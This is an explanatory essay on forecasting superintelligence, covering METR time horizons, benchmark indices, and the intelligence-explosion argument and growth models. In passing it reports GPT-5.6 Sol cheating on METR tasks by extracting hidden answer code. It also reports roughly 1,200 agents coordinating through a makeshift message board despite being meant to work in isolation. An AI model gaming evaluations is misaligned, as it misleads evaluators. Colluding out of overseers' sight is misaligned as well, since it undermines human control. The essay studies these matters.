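Any comparison between AI and people goes out of date within months, so people who forecast superintelligence rely mostly on trends. The best-known trend is in the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. If either pace continues, AI systems will be able to finish a year of a programmer's work between 2028 and 2030. That would not necessarily make them superintelligent, because an ordinary professional can also complete some very long tasks.

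### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed METR's central measure, the time horizon at 50% success, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent can complete with 50% reliability.

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts by timing people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. METR then gives a model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

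ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln H − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Those two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, so the model would still succeed about 36% of the time on a 35-hour task, about twice its 50% horizon.

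At 99% reliability, the curve gives a horizon of three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. METR (2026) also warns that its two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately, so the true figure could be quite different, but it is probably still far below 17 hours.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another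 third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to less than four

In spring 2025 the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had time horizons of around 110 minutes, and Wijk and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates of the more recent pace depend on the starting year and the tasks used. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with 109 days for that later period on the older tasks (METR, 2026). METR currently estimates a post-2023 doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

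Metavert took these recent figures from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
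| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Individual rows in the table deserve little weight. Opus 4.6's horizon is almost twice Gemini's at 50% reliability but shorter at 80%, and the intervals overlap so much that the order of most of these models is uncertain.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

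Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Metavert puts frontier models' time horizons at roughly 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes by the end of that year, so part of that year's rapid growth probably came from crossing this easier range. This can't explain the growth since then, because Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview are both well past that range, and the horizon more than tripled between them in about five months.

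### The tasks are running out

METR reported Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. In January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

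Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR would have to employ a skilled person for two weeks to time a single 80-hour task once, and for a year to time a task that takes a working year.

Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

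The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on how much compute an agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast frontier AI seems to improve.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figures, citing The Information. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

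### Extending the line

To extrapolate, divide the target length by the current horizon and count the doublings. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 and takes log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(125) ≈ 7.0. Starting from 16 hours in early April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, the dates are:

| Length of task | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 3.5 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
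|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so AI reached tasks that take people a working week close to the date implied by the faster trend. One model's result on a new set of tasks can't confirm a trend, but it is evidence against a return to the older pace, when task length doubled every seven months.

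The dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 55 hours, the dates on the faster schedule come about six months sooner, and if it was 8.5 hours, they come about three months later. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the horizon would take two more years to reach a working year.

The shape of the curve could also change. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It couldn't usefully fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

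Some people expect growth to get faster than exponential. Their reasoning, as Todd describes it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that a model that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A reader replied that junior programmers who handle multi-week features well aren't necessarily ready to lead a project for years. I. J. Good's argument about machines improving machines is another reason to expect acceleration, and it doesn't depend on how planning skills generalise.

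In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That date falls between September 2027 and early 2029, the dates the two schedules above give for a project of three working months (about 500 hours).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's trend depends on one family of tasks, mostly software. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks on many subjects. Combining them is difficult because models are seldom tested on the same benchmarks. New models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, and few people run old models on new ones.

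*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets round this with a statistical model that rates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve. If one model scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, those results show how far apart the tests are in difficulty. Researchers can then compare a second model that took only the easy test with a third that took only the hard one. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

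The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that the rate of improvement increased by 90%. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up later that year.

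Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's index with 154 points in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released ten months later, leads with 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The 12-point gain is close to 15 points a year, so scores kept rising at the faster pace in 2026 but did not speed up again. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November. Anthropic's internal version of the index showed a sharper jump with Mythos Preview.

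OpenAI's perplexity figures, by contrast, show a large acceleration in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models, tested on code from the company that was not in their training data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

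The index and the perplexity figures can both be right, because perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, and equal drops in it need not add equal numbers of index points. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, index scores at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the best such models' scores did overall. Much of their progress therefore came from later training and other changes that perplexity doesn't measure.

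### Compute, algorithms and cost

Developers make better models by using more compute and by using it more efficiently, and the two effects multiply. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with roughly a sixth of the training compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, to take a round number, the combined growth would be 24-fold, and algorithms would account for 56% of it (ln 6 / ln 24). *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60% or 80% for their share.

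Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that algorithms account for a large share of the improvement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said many took far fewer.

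Compute still matters. The 10²⁶ figure covers a single training run, not the experiments that led to the better methods. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A chip shortage could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as limit model size.

Efficiency gains also make a given level of ability much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on one PhD-level science test fell far faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Todd estimated that a one-hour coding task costs about $0.30 for an AI agent and $30 for a person.

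Companies can get last year's level of AI ability for a fraction of its old price, but the best models may cost more than before. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, and that the rental price of AI chips, which had historically dropped by about 30% a year, had just risen by 30% in four months.

### Would a longer horizon mean superintelligence?

METR's original tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, come with full instructions and have results that software can check. METR defines a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the project would finish it sooner. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR scored all of their work rather than only what automatic tests could check.

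The November update included tasks that need more judgment. Models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR now rates models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

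Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He inferred from Epoch AI's index that the best benchmark 80% horizon was 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for tasks inside the company and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matched the models more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

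Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its horizon would look very short.

If Naam is right about the size of the gap and it stays the same, real work follows the same trend with a delay. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, which take two years at the faster pace and four at the slower one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different absolute horizons, which supports a fixed gap. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. A few months of data from one company is thin evidence, but whether the gap is widening matters more for the forecast than the exact length of any model's horizon.

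Even on realistic tasks, these measures stop working near the level that superintelligence requires. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, and most benchmarks use answers that people worked out first. In the physics tests by Chandra and colleagues, some of those answers were wrong, so a model could lose marks for being right. Time horizons depend on how long people take to do a task, so they can't be measured on tasks that no person can do. An AI could also have a horizon of 2,000 hours and be better than a competent programmer only in speed and price.

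The units are also a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. People also design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do, so the 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizon may partly be an artefact of measurement. Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, can keep rising past the best human's, but they only give the odds of beating a particular opponent. None of these scales has a point at which superintelligence begins, so extending the trends can't show when it will arrive.

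## Why might human-level AI lead to superintelligence?

People who expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI mostly rely on an argument that predates today's systems. Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI that surpassed people at it could design a better AI, which could design a better one still, until the latest system was far beyond any human. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and it could fail at several steps.

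### The argument step by step

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people. The best-known version of this idea is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

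Good's machine is already cleverer than everyone when his argument starts. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added the steps that lead up to it. Chalmers, a philosopher, begins with AI at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to Altman's median. Next comes AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, as he defines it, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Combining the two texts gives this argument:

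1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Developers will be able to improve the method that produced it, and so build AI more intelligent than any human.
3. That AI will be better than people at designing AI.
4. When a designer becomes more intelligent, the best system it can design becomes more intelligent in at least the same proportion.
5. The cycle repeats often enough for the gains to add up to superintelligence.
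6. Nothing stops the AI systems, or the people in charge of them, from using these abilities.

The repetition in step 5 is only implicit in Good's text, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Step 6 covers what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. He thought the most likely ones were motivational, meaning that people or AI systems would choose not to build the next system. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had been much less hopeful about restraint. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that the competitive advantages are so large that a country which bans the technology only ensures that someone else gets it first.

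These writers took their dates from outside the argument, often from trends in computer hardware. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could still prove right. Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still doubt that superintelligence will follow within ten years.

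### Why AI might not stop at the median

The median describes human abilities, and nothing about how developers build AI makes it a natural place to stop. I. J. Good responded to the opposite view in the 1960s. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment. But he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence, though he gave no reason for the factor of two.

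Chalmers argues more carefully that this step depends on how the first human-level AI is made. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method so that it produces geniuses. Past a certain point, a more accurate simulation of a brain would be no more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning, which produced today's assistants, is easier to extend because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

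Software also has advantages that a median person lacks. An employer who wants a second median worker has to find and train another person, while a company with one median-level AI can make as many equally skilled copies as its chips can run. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists other advantages: developers can easily edit software without destroying the original, some kinds of AI could share memories, and electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons. But a language model performs a huge number of operations for each token, so it doesn't think ten million times faster than a person. METR's agents are only several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. Copies usually have to wait for the next model to share what they learn. Developers can train that model on the successful attempts of many copies, so that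 every copy of it has the lessons.

Games provide some evidence that AI can pass through the human range without stalling. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions how quickly Go programs had just improved without any AI redesigning itself. AI made similar progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within a few months of 2026. But games have clear goals and quick feedback. In work that lacks them, such as planning research at Epoch AI, models still fall short of a specialist and could stay near the human level for longer.

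### Does a better designer build a better designer?

Chalmers calls step 4 the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose that each AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, so it passes 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, and intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Both sequences begin with a 10% improvement, so someone who saw only the first round couldn't tell them apart.

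In defence of the thesis, Chalmers points out that small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The computer is partly the achievement of Turing's colleagues and of the mathematicians whose work he built on, so we can't use it to measure the difference between his brain and an average one.

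A 10% gain in intelligence also presupposes a meaningful scale, and today's scales have arbitrary units. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates it without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first. If AI systems get better at writing AI systems, and better programming brings better scientific reasoning, then both abilities will grow explosively.

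The restated argument can fail if the two abilities don't improve together. A system might become an extraordinary programmer but remain mediocre at settling disputes or running a hospital. The 2026 results make this a serious possibility, since the best models are much stronger at physics calculations than at ordinary office work. Chalmers replies that such a programmer might still be good at creating other systems that have the missing ability. That may be true, but the programmer would have to know what good work looks like in that field.

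The restatement also lowers the starting point, because an AI below human level overall could begin the cycle if it is good enough at improving AI, although Chalmers thought this unlikely in practice. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own work best. If so, an assistant's skill at AI research matters more than its rank among adults in general, and an assistant with a poor memory for past meetings could still start an intelligence explosion.

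### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. According to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom counts a system as the collective form only if its overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current system across many very general fields. Today's companies and universities therefore don't qualify, even though they can do much more than one person.

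The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one. Extra minds help most when they can divide the work and do the parts at the same time, though they then have to spend some effort communicating.

Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so all of them could achieve the same things in the end. Vinge questioned whether speed would lead to quality. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a thousand years of life at high speed would give a dog any human insight. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a fast human-level AI could study its own design, which a dog can't do at any speed. Still, speed and numbers are the easiest to increase by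 spending money, and they don't automatically produce quality.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many expert-level AI researchers one company could run. They divide the number of tokens the company can generate in a day by the number that a day of research takes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues use this as the equivalent of one researcher's working day:

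10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Software can work three eight-hour shifts a day, so about 7 million agents running at once would do the work of 20 million people.

Chan and colleagues allow for the number of tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. Their estimate shrinks in proportion if that is wrong:

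| Tokens per researcher-day | Same running cost as today | Ten times the cost | A hundred times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 20 million | 2 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 5 million | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |

The assumption about cost could easily be wrong at first, since new abilities often appear in the most expensive models. The estimate also devotes all of OpenAI's capacity to research, although the company has more than a billion users to serve. The figure of 500,000 tokens is how much models wrote in up to eight hours, and they might need more or fewer to match a good researcher's day of work. Still, even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the workforce would be larger than any AI company has now.

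The workforce could then grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many researchers in roughly eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Better hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so growth from software improvements alone would take longer.

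### Do many median minds add up to an exceptional one?

The 20 million copies are assumed to be experts. A company with only median-level AI could run about as many, but it is much less clear what they would achieve.

Many median minds can substitute for a more talented one when the work is a search and someone can recognise the right answer. If a median mind has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on the key idea, 20 million independent attempts should produce it about 20 times. More attempts won't help if the idea is beyond a median mind altogether. Copies of one model are also far from independent. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and more copies would probably have made little difference on those tasks.

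History gives unclear evidence about how much extra researchers speed up progress. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter said that Europe produced Newton when its population was under 200 million, and that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as Vienna did but not a thousand Mozarts. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, which would mean that adding scientists achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and said that many laboratories could do the first experiments but each later one was much harder. The same person doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down. That seems right, and it suggests that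 extra researchers do speed up progress, but by far less than in proportion to their number.

Chan and colleagues similarly argue from the reverse case that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. Ten times as many researchers might not speed it up by as much, because the existing ones may already be working on the best ideas. Chan and colleagues also accept that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. They think this is a reason standard models might underestimate an explosion, since each gain in ability would then help more than the same gain in numbers. But it would also mean that a company with millions of AIs at the level of the median human might have to wait for more capable ones before research sped up much.

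Ord makes a related distinction between more labour and more intelligence. Several recent models of self-improvement measure progress by how efficiently AI uses compute, so progress in these models means more AI workers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, because AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent. A labour explosion of AI workers with median human ability could transform the economy without producing anything Chalmers would call superintelligence.

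### Intelligence outside the brain

Good compares his machine with "any man", but no single person designs a modern AI system. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding stresses that new machines come from a large system, not human ingenuity alone. He quotes Naam, who wrote in 2010 that people working together, with software and huge stores of knowledge, already form superhuman intelligences. An AI could be a better designer than every individual engineer at OpenAI and still be worse than OpenAI as a whole. This leaves a gap between steps 2 and 3 of the argument.

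François Chollet, who devised the first ARC test, went further in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He sees a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he thinks the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does. In his view, most of what makes people capable is in their civilisation, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

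Chollet complains that believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. MIRI replies that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have seemed magical to someone from 1517. The chimpanzee is the better example because chimpanzees share the planet with people and have not built a civilisation, so differences between brains must matter a great deal. The example from 1517 arguably helps Chollet, because human brains have hardly changed since then and nearly all of the "magic" came from growing knowledge, better tools and more people.

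An intelligence explosion is possible even if Chollet is right that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain. AI assistants learn from civilisation's written record and use its software, so much of that external intelligence is available to them too. They lack unwritten knowledge and the results of experiments that nobody has done. The workforce estimate also helps fill the gap in Good's argument, because millions of cooperating agents would compete with OpenAI as an organisation.

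James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas discuss that possibility in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They expect intelligence to take a social and plural form. This is not far from the view of Good (1962), who wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, "it would be a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. The plural form matters more for control, because overseers would have to watch how agents work together as well as what each of them does. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

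David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into separate claims. The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. Chollet's objection concerns the quantity that is supposed to grow, general intelligence, while diminishing returns could prevent the acceleration. The discontinuity might not happen even if there were an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, accept that superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still take as long as before.

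### Software, chips and factories

AI could help improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips, or expanding the industry that makes them. Vinge based his forecast on hardware. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the bigger obstacle, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also said that an intelligence explosion could happen without a "speed explosion", and vice versa. In a speed explosion, AI designs faster processors and then runs on them, which lets it design the next ones sooner.

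Chan and colleagues focus on software, which includes training data, algorithms and the way a company organises its research. A company can use an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, with the chips it already has. Better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, even though AI already helps design them.

In the industrial route, AI-controlled robots build and run more chip factories and the power stations that supply them. Chan and colleagues mention only automating chip production, but the same idea extends to the rest of the supply chain. This route requires physical skills that AI assistants lack, but it could continue after the possible software improvements on a fixed number of chips had run out.

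A ten-year forecast depends heavily on how long each round takes. If a new generation of chips and factories took three years, about three rounds would fit into a decade, and each would have to multiply ability by nearly five to reach 100 times the starting level. With gains of 10% a round, it would take 49 rounds, so each could last only about two and a half months, which is possible for software but not for factories.

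## When would self-improvement speed up instead of fading out?

Self-improvement speeds up when each gain in AI adds enough research capacity to bring the next gain sooner. It fades when new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. The most important number in economists' standard equation for this is r, the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Published central estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 1.9, and most are uncertain enough to allow either outcome.

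### The growth model

The equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, who was studying how research raises productivity across a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to software quality, A, which researchers usually define by how little compute a model needs. If A is 1 in 2024, and a year later developers can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, then A is 3 in 2025. The model is:

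dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is how fast A rises, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for each other's results.

The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

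(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. Diminishing returns like this are normal. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI researchers have also used up some of their easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of discoveries that can't be made again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

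While people do the research, a company can offset diminishing returns by hiring. Under full automation, better software takes the place of hiring. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

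r is the number of times A doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. The same chips can then run four times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, so the workforce grows too slowly and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

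In this model, self-improvement that fades out still continues, but more and more slowly in relative terms. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, A eventually grows like the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but has no ceiling. In reality there must be a ceiling, and Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI has taken over AI research.

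### From 17 months to 75

To see how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. These make r about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how fast better software is already cutting the compute needed for training. Nine doublings then take:

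4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software is 512 times as efficient as at the start, and progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks.

Modest changes to the exponents lead to very different results. All the rows below start with the same 4.5-month doubling:

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
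|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 15% longer | 75 months | 0.3 times today's |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same | 41 months | Today's |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 18% shorter | 21 months | 6 times today's |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 times today's |

The bottom two rows have the same r but different speeds. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply.

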